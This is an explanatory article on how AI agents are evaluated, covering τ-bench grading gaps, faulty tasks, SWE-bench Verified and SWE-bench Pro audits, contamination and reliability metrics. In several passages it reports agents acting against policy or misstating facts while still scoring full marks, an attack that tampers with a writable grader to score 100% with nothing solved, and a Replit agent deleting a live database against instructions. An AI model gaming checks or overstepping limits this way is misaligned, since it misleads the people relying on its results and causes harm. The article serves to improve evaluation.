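# Evaluating generative and agentic AI systems: where current tests of reliability and safety fall short, and the shared methods proposed

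## What an evaluation measures, and what changes when a system acts over many steps

An evaluation of an AI system is a structured test in which someone sets the system tasks under known conditions and scores what it does. Developers use evaluations to decide whether a system is ready for release, and buyers and regulators treat the results as evidence that it works and is safe. Most evaluation methods were developed for models that take an input and return an output, such as a label, a translation or an answer to an exam question. An AI agent instead pursues a goal over several steps by choosing actions and using tools, for instance to search a database or issue a payment, and by the end it may have changed something in the world. Many researchers doubt that the older methods work for agents, for reasons that involve a few concepts from measurement.

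Developers usually test their own systems. Third-party evaluators are organisations that test systems they neither build nor deploy. Adopters are organisations that buy or deploy an AI system for their own work, and they often have little evidence about it except scores that others have published.

### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare systems. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for customer-service agents. In 50 of its tasks, the agent works for an airline, handling requests such as cancellations and refunds. The environment, meaning the simulated or real system in which the agent acts, is a mock reservation system with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has 13 tools, six of which change the database. A second language model plays the customer, working from an instruction that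 the agent never sees.

The agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. τ-bench uses a simple scaffold. The model reads the airline's policy, then on each turn either writes to the customer or calls a tool, for at most 30 actions. The harness, the software that runs the test, loads the database, connects the agent, enforces the action limit and saves the trajectory, the full record of the agent's steps on one attempt at a task.

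The last part of an evaluation is the grader, which is the program, person or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded or was safe. τ-bench uses a program that compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one outcome that the task's writers marked as correct, and searches the agent's messages for facts the customer needed. An attempt scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise, and the headline score is the average.

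Testers can affect that average without changing the model. Clearer prompts, more tools or a higher limit on actions may raise it. Adjusting these to test what a model can do is called elicitation.

### From an answer to a trajectory

Graders need only the answer to score a question-answering test, but an agent's final message is much weaker evidence that it succeeded. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Testers also have to control the starting conditions. Files or altered records left over from one attempt can hurt or help the next, as El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, so the test harness has to restore the environment each time.

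Checking the final state catches false claims of success, but it misses cases where the agent reaches the right result by the wrong steps. Under τ-bench's airline policy, an economy passenger who booked more than 24 hours ago can cancel only if the airline has cancelled the flight, or if she bought travel insurance and her reason is health or weather. The agent must ask for her reason, list the actions it is about to take and get an explicit yes. It must also check her eligibility, because the booking software does not.

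Suppose an insured passenger who has fallen ill asks to cancel her reservation. A careful agent asks why, looks up her insurance, reads back the details and cancels once she confirms. A careless agent finds the reservation and cancels it immediately. Both leave the database in the same state, with the same refund due to the same card, so a grader that compares databases gives both full marks. But the careless agent would also refund an insured passenger who cancelled because of a missed meeting, even though the airline owed that passenger nothing.

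Yao and colleagues knew of this gap: they warn that full marks may be necessary for a successful attempt without being sufficient, and mention an agent that issues a return before the customer has confirmed it. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often such things happen. They ran three models on τ-bench (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3), with four attempts per task, and had GPT-5 read the trajectories as a judge model, that is, a language model in the role of grader. It looked for six faults:

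- actions against policy
- false statements about policy
- claims that did not match what the agent had done
- invented data
- disregard of the customer's stated wishes
- unanswered questions

Between 27% and 78% of the attempts that had earned full marks contained at least one, depending on the model and the domain. In one such attempt, GPT-5 looked up a customer who claimed Gold membership, received a record listing her as a regular member, and transferred her to a human with a note that called her a Gold member. The attempt scored 1 because the task required only that the agent look up her profile and leave the database unchanged.

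The upper figure counts all six faults equally, so a misquoted baggage allowance disqualifies an attempt just as a forbidden refund does. If we count only the airline cases where the agent acted against policy, the share of tainted successes falls to roughly 11% for GPT-5, 15% for Kimi and 29% for Mistral (calculated from the published case counts). GPT-5 also judged its own runs, and judge models tend to rate output from their own family higher. Cao and colleagues read all 131 flagged airline cases and upheld about 94% or slightly more, which largely settles the worry about false alarms, but not about faults the judge missed. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so the rates are dated, but the grading still has the same blind spot.

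### What a score can stand for

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is meant to measure. Yao and colleagues checked this on their own benchmark by deleting the policy document from the agent's instructions. The score of GPT-4o, the best model they tried, fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks. On the retail tasks, where the agent handles orders and returns for a shop, it fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. The retail score is therefore weak evidence of rule-following, since the agent did nearly as well without the rules. Construct validity depends partly on two narrower properties, task validity (a task can be solved if and only if the agent has the ability being tested) and outcome validity (the grader reports success if and only if the task was really done).

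External validity is whether a result holds outside the conditions of the test. In τ-bench, the refund agent's customer is a language model following a script. Real customers sometimes send photographs of boarding passes or stop replying partway through. A τ-bench score is evidence of how the agent would perform with real customers only to the extent that the simulated customer resembles them.

Tests develop two further problems as they age. The first is contamination, which occurs when test tasks or answers get into a model's training data, so that a high score may reflect memory. Test makers sometimes plant a unique string, called a canary, to mark their files as off limits for training. El Filali and Bedar recount that OpenAI left one large benchmark, BigBench, out of its results for GPT-4 because the model had memorised the canary. The second problem is saturation, which occurs when scores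 are so high that a test no longer distinguishes between systems. Developers can still use a saturated test to check updates, since a sudden drop in the score shows that an update has broken something.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent behaves, as distinct from its average success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats τ-bench as well suited to measuring reliability because long dialogues expose inconsistency and accumulating errors. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, which suits a programmer who can generate several solutions and keep the one that works. The simplest measure of reliability, pass^k, comes from Yao and colleagues. It is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is closer to what an airline cares about when many customers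 bring the same request.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. With eight attempts:

| Success per attempt | At least one of 8 succeeds (pass@8) | All 8 succeed (pass^8) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | over 99.9% | 6% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 92% |

An agent that succeeds nine times in ten will succeed on all eight of eight attempts less than half the time. Pass@8 does not distinguish this agent from a much better or much worse one.

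Benchmarks average over tasks of unequal difficulty, so raising the average success rate to the kth power can underestimate pass^k. An agent that always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth has an average of 90% and a pass^8 of 90%. Real agents fall somewhere between this case and one where every task has the same chance of success. GPT-5 averaged 79% on the retail tasks in the tests by Cao and colleagues. If every task had carried the same 79% chance, pass^4 would have been 39%, but the measured figure was 58% because the failures were concentrated on particular tasks. Concentrated failures are better for an adopter than randomly scattered ones, provided that the adopter can identify those requests and send them to a person.

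### Do errors compound?

The chances of success also multiply across the steps of a single attempt. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step goes right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the attempt. The chance of finishing is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step it is about 90%, so a small gain per step makes a large difference to a long task.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) of the University of Oxford found some empirical support for this picture in earlier results on research-engineering tasks of different lengths. A constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to complete the task fitted the data well. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and would succeed a quarter of the time at twice that length.

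The 37% is only an illustration, partly because agents can notice and repair errors. In a τ-bench run that Cao and colleagues describe, Kimi mistyped a customer's identifier, then corrected the spelling and retrieved his profile. If an agent catches and fixes half of its errors, the effective failure rate drops to 0.5% per step and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises to about 61%. But an agent cannot undo a payment that has already gone out, and some repairs themselves break rules. Later in the same run, the booking system rejected the customer's travel certificate, and the agent switched to his gift card without asking him again, yet the attempt scored 1.

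Errors are also correlated. An agent that misreads the refund policy at the start will apply the misreading at every later step, while one that reads it correctly may make no mistakes. We can therefore infer very little about whole attempts from an average per-step success rate of 99%. If each attempt has 100 steps, 99% of attempts are error-free when all the errors fall in one attempt out of a hundred, but none are when every attempt contains exactly one error.

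Ord has since dropped the constant rate, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the chance of failing at any given point probably falls as the task proceeds. One plausible reason is that attempts based on a basic misunderstanding fail early, leaving the sound ones running. If the chance does fall, agents do better than the constant-rate model predicts on tasks longer than their half-life and worse on shorter ones. Extrapolating from an agent's half-life to a short task such as a refund would therefore overestimate the agent's reliability.

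### The charge against existing methods

Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) argue in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* that many existing evaluation practices, which researchers developed for static or narrow models, are ill-suited to systems that act on their own over time. They say that policymakers, developers and deployers therefore lack the measurements they need to assess risk. The paper, published in April 2026, recaps an October 2025 workshop that the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, hosted with Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley. More than 40 people from government, universities, civil society and industry attended.

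They sort the gaps into two groups. The first group contains problems that are specific to agents or much greater with them. Results vary from run to run, which a single accuracy score cannot capture. Agents also need testing in field conditions, through pilots and monitored trials with real users. Performance depends on the domain, so skill on general tasks may not carry over to a particular business. The second group, inherited from language-model testing, consists of contamination, overfitting (developers tune systems to a benchmark until the score stops being informative), and cost. Accuracy figures often leave out the cost of running the agent, and good evaluations are themselves expensive.

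The line between generative and agentic systems is loose, since language models also give different answers on different runs. But an agent can act on a bad answer, for example by issuing a refund, before anyone can discard it.

The recap summarizes expert discussion, not an experiment, and other sources support some of its claims better than others. Run-to-run variation is well documented, including in the pass^k results. On domain dependence, Cao and colleagues found that Mistral beat Kimi on retail tasks by 68% to 61% but lost on airline tasks by 40% to 48%. This is consistent with the claim, though with only 50 airline tasks the second gap could be partly luck. Omitting cost matters too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports the price of each run on the airline tasks, where DeepSeek R1 cost about $30 and scored 10%, while DeepSeek V3 cost about $11 and scored 18%. Tabassi and colleagues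 give no measurement of the gap between benchmark and field performance, which is probably the most important gap to an adopter.

### What other fields do, and three proposed remedies

In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) draw three lessons from industries that have long had to predict field behaviour from tests. First, tests should track real-world risk both before and after release. Reports to a US database of vaccine side effects helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and health authorities then adjusted the dosage for males aged 12 to 17. Second, measures should change as people learn. Car safety first focused on driver error, then on how well the car protects its occupants in a crash, and in Europe it later included pedestrians and cyclists. Third, institutions need funding, since the long experiments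 behind food and drug regulation required an agency that could organise them.

The analogy has limits, some of which Weidinger and colleagues state. A drug has an intended use, but developers deliberately leave generative AI open-ended, which makes it harder to decide what a test should target. Developers may also replace a model within months of its evaluation, whereas a drug's formula stays the same. The feedback loop seems to be the part of the analogy that applies best to AI. An airline that finds a wrongly paid refund in its complaints can turn that case into a test task the same week.

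Three remedies recur in proposals for agents. Shared test infrastructure, meaning common harnesses and environments, should remove score differences that come only from how each tester built the test. Reference datasets, which are maintained sets of tasks with agreed answers or criteria that many parties use, should replace tasks that are faulty, leaked or peculiar to one tester. Standard metrics, meaning agreed definitions of what to report, should stop testers from publishing figures that share a name but measure different things.

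Two examples show why the first and third are needed. On τ-bench's airline tasks, GPT-5 scored 60% in tests by Cao and colleagues but 30% on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which used a different scaffold and perhaps other settings. Results also depend on how a metric is calculated. Suppose an agent succeeds on nine of ten attempts at a task. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^8 as the share of all possible groups of eight attempts that contain no failure, which gives 20%. El Filali and Bedar raise the observed success rate to the eighth power, which gives 43%. The second method overstates reliability on average when there are few attempts.

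Reference datasets are harder to get right, because contamination and overfitting become more likely once many developers report scores on the same public tasks. Tabassi and colleagues therefore ask for holdout environments that differ meaningfully from anything in training. Someone has to build these environments, keep them private and replace them as they leak.

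## SWE-bench Verified and τ-bench: widely used agent tests with faulty tasks and grading

### The agent that did nothing

In some of τ-bench's airline tasks, the simulated customer asks for something the airline's policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, finds that the policy does not allow the change, and refuses. Refusing does not change the database, so Yao and colleagues recorded an unchanged database as the correct outcome for these tasks.

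In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran an agent that returned an empty response to every customer. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, compared with about 35% for the GPT-4o agent that Yao and colleagues tested. On the retail tasks, where few requests call for a refusal, the empty agent scored 6%. Another agent that printed the whole database scored slightly higher, with 40% and 9.6%, because its output included whatever facts the grader searched for.

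The empty agent compares even better with real agents on pass^k. Because it behaves identically every time, its pass^k is 38% for any k, while a real agent's usually falls as k grows.

An agent can deserve these 38 points if it checks the ticket and politely refuses to change it, and it loses them if it gives in and makes the change. However, the grader cannot distinguish a correct refusal from silence. The refusal tasks are worth keeping, because airlines care a great deal about whether customers can talk an agent into a refund, but it would be better for the grader to check that the agent retrieved the booking and told the customer no.

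### Errors in half of the airline tasks

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports faults that lower scores. The researchers searched trajectories from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for tasks that almost every agent failed or that stronger models failed relatively often. They then used judge models, without access to the scores, to assess from the trajectories whether each attempt deserved a pass. Finally, they checked each task by hand.

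They counted 25 faulty tasks out of 50. In nine, the reference answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, so the conversation could lead to a different outcome from the one the grader checked for. The other eight had errors in the database or the grading.

Without these 25 tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This doubling is mostly arithmetic, though Kirgis and colleagues present it as a large amount of hidden capability. An average of 20.8% over 50 tasks is equivalent to 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% over 25 tasks is equivalent to 10, so the agents averaged under 2% on the discarded half. Removing the half of a test on which no agent scores always doubles the average. The hand check, which showed that the tasks were often at fault, is more informative.

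Their search started from failures, so it was unlikely to find tasks that agents pass too easily. An agent that does nothing may well still pass some tasks in the cleaned set. In 13 of the set's 25 tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, though their pass^5 scores were roughly the same.

For each τ-bench task, Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction, ran GPT-4 Turbo on it, read the trajectory and revised the wording until they saw no ambiguity. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those with low success rates. But this check also misses tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, because their success rates are high.

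### Two links between ability and score

Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for inferring an ability from a score. Task validity requires that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability, and outcome validity requires that an attempt passes if and only if it solves the task. Each condition can fail in two directions, so there are four kinds of fault.

| | Score too high | Score too low |
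|---|---|---|
| **Task validity** | An agent without the ability can complete the task, for example by finding the answer in a file | An agent with the ability cannot complete the task, for example because the database is wrong |
| **Outcome validity** | The grader passes a bad attempt, for example because its tests skip a case | The grader fails a good attempt, for example because the reference answer breaks the policy |

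The empty agent's success could count as a failure of either task validity or outcome validity, depending on how we define the task. If the task is only to leave the database unchanged, the agent completed it without any knowledge of airline rules, which is a failure of task validity. If the task is to check the ticket and turn the customer down, the agent did not do it but the grader passed it anyway, which is a failure of outcome validity. Zhu and colleagues treat the 38% as a task-validity problem in their introduction, but in their item-by-item assessment they count it against outcome validity and give τ-bench full marks for task validity. The second reading seems more useful because it identifies the grader as the part to fix.

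### An audit of ten benchmarks

To find out how common such faults are, Zhu and colleagues collected 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI developers used between January 2024 and March 2025 or that had won awards at academic conferences. They assessed ten of them, all open-source. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, seven in task validity, and all ten had limitations in how their builders reported results.

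These counts mix serious faults with minor ones. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, is one of the seven with task flaws only because its prompt does not specify the versions of tools such as Python. The measured effects are more informative:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Type of flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance software jobs | The agent can alter the tests that grade it | 100% is possible with no job done |
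| KernelBench | Writes fast code for graphics processors | The tests vary their inputs too little | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Tasks on websites | Lenient text matching and an unreliable judge model | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Operates a computer | Live websites changed after release | 28 points too low for one agent |

The SWE-Lancer figure is the score an agent could get by cheating, not evidence that any agent on the leaderboard cheated. The KernelBench figure comes from code that an AI system had produced. Zhu and colleagues had a model write extra test cases, checked them by hand, and reran the existing code against them. WebArena's problem is smaller. One task asks for the total time of a walk followed by a drive, and the reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent gave two figures that add up to 53 minutes, and the judge model accepted them.

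Several of the same researchers had also built CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications, and they tested their method on it. They reported a correction of 33 percentage points. The main fault was a grader that treated traces of an attempted attack as proof of success, which inflated scores by 32.5 points. The team found another fault because agents succeeded at one type of attack suspiciously often. The cause was a shortcut in the test network, and success rates fell by 10% when the team closed it.

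The ten benchmarks are not a random sample, so the seven-in-ten figure can't be generalized to all agent benchmarks. But these are the tests developers cite when they release models, so one might have expected them to be better than average.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three parts.

The part on task validity has ten items about tools, the environment and the implementation. One requires that the agent have no access to the correct answers, and SWE-Lancer fails it.

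The part on outcome validity groups its items by type of grader, because a program that compares databases makes different errors from a judge model. One item for graders that compare states requires the correct end state to be too complex for trivial actions to produce. τ-bench fails this item because the correct end state for its refusal tasks is the same as the starting state.

The part on reporting lists 13 items that builders should publish. One is the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, met this item, by including results for a search engine. This item probably offers the most benefit for the effort of any on the list. Running an empty agent takes almost no work, and Yao and colleagues would have seen the 38% before they published.

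Another reporting item is an estimate of how far known faults shift the scores. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with BIRD, a benchmark in which agents translate questions into database queries. If a share e of the reference answers is wrong and an agent's measured score is s, they estimate the true score as e + (1 − 2e)s. With 11.65% of answers wrong, a measured 80% becomes about 73%. The formula assumes that a wrong reference answer always reverses the verdict, and that passes and failures are affected at the same rate. The assumption of equal rates would not hold for the faults that Kirgis and colleagues found in τ-bench, which almost always turned good attempts into failures. The formula would lower any score above 50%, although these faults had already made the measured score too low.

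### SWE-bench Verified as a reference dataset

τ-bench's builders wrote its tasks themselves. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from real software development, and its history shows what can happen to a test once a whole industry relies on it.

Each problem starts from an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature, in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. It has to produce a patch, a set of edits to the code.

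The benchmark grades the patch with unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of behaviour. The project's developers supplied these tests along with the original fix. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. The others pass before and after the fix, and catch patches that break something else. The patch must pass all the tests, which the agent cannot see.

Using the developers' own tests makes grading easy and repeatable, but they wrote those tests to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, in which the issue reported that a setting had no effect. The hidden test required a deprecation warning in the exact words the developers had settled on in a later discussion, so an agent that saw only the issue had almost no chance of passing.

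OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench recruited 93 software developers to screen 1,699 problems. Three developers judged each problem, and a serious objection from any one was enough to exclude it. The developers flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions, and the screening removed 68.3% in all. OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining problems for SWE-bench Verified, which it released in August 2024.

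GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one. Part of the rise could have come from easier problems, since the new set has fewer that take a long time to solve. But scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed unfair problems as well as hard ones.

SWE-bench Verified scores became a standard part of new model announcements. OpenAI also used the test as one measure of model autonomy under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking dangerous capabilities. For that purpose, a test that marks correct solutions as wrong is worse than one that overstates a model's ability, because it could hide a capability that calls for safeguards.

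A year after the screening, 26 of the 500 problems still had tests that accepted wrong patches, according to *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026). Zhu and colleagues describe one such problem, in which a plotting library was supposed to ignore missing values. The test used only data with values missing from both columns at once, so a patch that failed when just one column had a missing value could still pass. Such tests raised average scores by only about two points, but systems near the top of the leaderboard were so close together that 24% of the top 50 positions were wrong.

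### Why OpenAI stopped using it

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked anything they flagged.

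At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description did not specify. For example, one set of tests imported a function by a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that used a different name crashed the tests. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One such problem came from a fix that resolved three issues, but its description covered only one. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

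The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems OpenAI audited, out of 500. OpenAI chose them because o3 often failed them, so unfair tests are likely to be more common among them than in the full set. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of all 500. The true share could be higher, since the other 362 problems were not audited. Their tests are unlikely to reject nearly every correct patch, because o3 solved those problems reliably, but some could easily be too lenient.

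Even the lower figure makes high scores hard to interpret. If all 82 problems were impossible, no agent could legitimately score above 83.6%, less than three percentage points above the best score at the time.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination. Its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-problem test, about as much as the best score had risen in six months.

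OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some problems. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have given some away, so a judge model checked the strongest cases for leaks, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples they published. The results are good evidence that each model had seen some of the problems, but we can't tell from them how many, or how much the exposure raised the models' scores. OpenAI had predicted this exposure when it launched the dataset, since the issues and their fixes were already public.

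### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released five months earlier. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes the problems as harder and more varied, with code that models had not yet seen. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But OpenAI had not yet audited the new benchmark's tests as it had those of SWE-bench Verified.

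It did so afterwards, and in July 2026 it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision on each, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4%). Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 and found 249 broken (34.1%). The 30% applies to the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. But neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through, so there may be more broken tasks.

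Many of the faults were familiar ones, either overly strict tests or descriptions that omitted requirements. Some descriptions were misleading, and some tests covered so little that incomplete fixes passed. The human reviewers named this poor coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is odd for a test with so many unfair tasks. Not counting thin tests, which make passing easier, between 23% and 25% of the tasks have flaws that should mostly make a correct fix fail. An agent that failed all of those tasks could score at most about 77%, so the best model must have passed some of them by luck, by skill at guessing what the original developers wanted, or by knowing the answers.

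OpenAI has an interest in these findings, since the tests rank its models against its competitors'. It also selected the 138 problems based on where one of its own models failed. But it had helped build SWE-bench Verified and had endorsed SWE-bench Pro, so both audits reflected badly on its earlier judgment.

Outside evidence mostly agrees with OpenAI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the test itself, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post by one person who audited all of SWE-bench Pro, reports that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. The top of that range is close to OpenAI's figure for the same kinds of fault. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had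 already dropped the benchmark. It had found some models copying solutions from the projects' own records of past changes. These checks support the overall verdict better than they support any exact percentage of faulty tasks.

OpenAI did not name a replacement when it withdrew its recommendation. It called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, instead of problems taken from old projects. In February it had cited its own GDPval as an example. Experts write GDPval's tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results, which is expensive.

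### Would the checklist have caught these faults?

Zhu and colleagues scored both τ-bench and SWE-bench Verified in 2025. Most of the other findings came later, so we can compare them with those scores.

| Fault | Matching item on the checklist | Score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| An empty agent passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks | Trivial actions cannot produce the correct end state | Fail |
| 25 of the 50 airline tasks have errors | Someone has verified the reference answers and confirmed that each task is solvable | Pass |
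| SWE-bench Verified accepts some wrong patches | The builders measure the quality of the tests, for example by how much code they exercise | Fail |
| SWE-bench Verified rejects some correct patches | Someone has verified the tests | Pass |
| Models have seen SWE-bench Verified's problems | The builders take measures against contamination | Fail |
| An agent can tamper with SWE-bench Verified's grading | The agent is isolated from the answers, and the implementation has no weaknesses | Pass |

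The last row refers to an attack that Zhang and colleagues describe. It solved no problems but scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and a third benchmark, because the grader ran in an environment that the agent could modify.

The checklist had a relevant item for every fault, but half of the scores were wrong. The assessors seem to have relied too much on descriptions of how the builders had worked. They passed τ-bench on the correctness of its answers because its paper describes a manual check. They also passed SWE-bench Verified on the quality of its tests, even though they noted beside the score that the paper mentions no verification. In fact, 93 developers had screened the problems and many faults remained, so a builder can honestly report that a dataset was verified when it still contains many errors.

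A more reliable method is to run the grader on attempts whose correct verdict is already known, as Zhang and colleagues do before they trust any benchmark's grader. The reference solution must pass, while an empty attempt and an attempt with a necessary step removed must both fail. Deleting one of the grader's checks must change the verdict on at least one attempt. Three repeated runs must agree, and a person settles any surprising verdict. These checks would have immediately exposed the fault in τ-bench's refusal tasks.

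These checks would not have exposed the overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified. For that benchmark, Zhang and colleagues use the original fix, an empty patch, and the original fix with one line missing. None of these is a correct fix written differently from the original, so a test that requires a particular function name would pass every check. Builders could catch such tests by asking a developer who has read only the issue to write a fix, then checking whether that fix passes. This takes hours of skilled work per problem, which probably explains why it is rare.

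Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro two months after the checklist appeared. The main faults in the benchmark's tests fall under items already on the checklist, so publishing it was evidently not enough to prevent them.

### Keeping a reference dataset usable

Most of these faults came to light after release, so a dataset that many parties rely on needs maintenance as well as careful construction.

Benchmark maintainers need to number their versions, and testers need to state which one they used. GPT-4o scored 16% on one edition of SWE-bench and 33.2% on another, a larger gap than most generations of models produce. Even a version number may not show exactly which problems were run. Epoch AI runs only the 484 of 500 SWE-bench Verified problems that it could validate on its own infrastructure, so its scores are not strictly comparable with scores on the full set. Test environments also need to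 be frozen, because tasks can break when the software or sites they rely on change. In OSWorld, 13 of 46 browser tasks broke because the live websites they used had changed.

Hidden tasks slow down contamination, but someone has to write new ones, because the solutions to old GitHub issues are already public. Hiding tasks also prevents outsiders from finding errors in them, and outsiders found many of the errors described here. Kirgis and colleagues suggest giving independent evaluators controlled access to private test records, and the same arrangement could work for hidden tasks. Builders should also review tasks thoroughly before hiding them. For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a customer-service test with emotional customers, the builders validated the reference solutions by automatic replay and had people review all 580 tasks, of which 101 needed correction.

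Reporting errors in a benchmark does not ensure that anyone fixes them. *SALUS* (2026) found errors in 68 of 200 tasks sampled at random from BIRD, so the 34% rate applies to the full development set of 1,534 tasks, give or take about seven percentage points. When BIRD's maintainers updated the benchmark in November 2025, they changed only 21 of the 68. The person who audited SWE-bench Pro reported the problems to its maintainers and got no reply. Kirgis and colleagues learned only after finishing their analysis that another team had already found many of the same errors in τ-bench. They propose a public registry of known faults for each benchmark, which would at least prevent such duplication.

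A retirement rule would define in advance when a test is no longer useful. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified after 18 months and SWE-bench Pro five months after recommending it, each time after an audit it had chosen to run. One possible rule is to retire or reissue a test once known faults could account for most of the best system's failures. Both benchmarks would have met this condition. At least 16.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, and the best system failed 19.1%. About 30% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro were broken, and the best system failed 19.7%. The maintainer should set the threshold before the first scores come in, and should not be a company whose models are on the leaderboard.

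## The Princeton study of agent reliability

Even a test with sound tasks and a sound grader tends to produce a single number, the share of attempts that succeed, which counts all failures equally. In July 2025 an AI coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live production database against its instructions. On a benchmark that reports a success rate, this would lower the assistant's score no more than misnaming a folder.

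The incident is one of the motivating examples in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study by Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University. They propose twelve metrics of agent behaviour and apply them to 15 models. They released the study in February 2026 and later revised it for the machine-learning conference ICML, adding newer models and correcting a formula. They conclude that accuracy improved greatly over two years, but reliability improved only slightly. Their evidence is much stronger for some metrics than for others.

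### Four dimensions from safety engineering

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers judge critical systems in fields such as aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and rail signalling. Four concerns kept recurring:

- **Consistency** is whether a system behaves the same way under the same conditions. US aviation rules require flight-critical software to run deterministically.
- **Robustness** is whether it keeps working when conditions change. Aviation sensors have to cope with extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration.
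- **Predictability** is whether its failures can be foreseen. The US nuclear regulator models thousands of ways in which a reactor could fail. For an agent, the study asks whether its stated confidence gives warning of a failure.
- **Safety** is how much harm results when something goes wrong. US aviation aims for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

The study covers ordinary variation and accidental faults, but not deliberate attacks. "Safety" here refers only to the harm an agent causes while doing its assigned work.

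Reliability engineers normally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. This definition is hard to apply to agents because nobody can list all the requests an agent will receive, its tools and data keep changing, and people disagree about whether an agent has failed if it reaches the right result by forbidden steps. Rabanser and colleagues therefore offer their metrics as a first way to measure reliability, and expect formal definitions to follow.

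### The twelve metrics

| Dimension | Metric | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same types of action in similar proportions |
| | Action order | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and the number of calls vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | How much of its success rate the agent keeps when tools time out or return errors |
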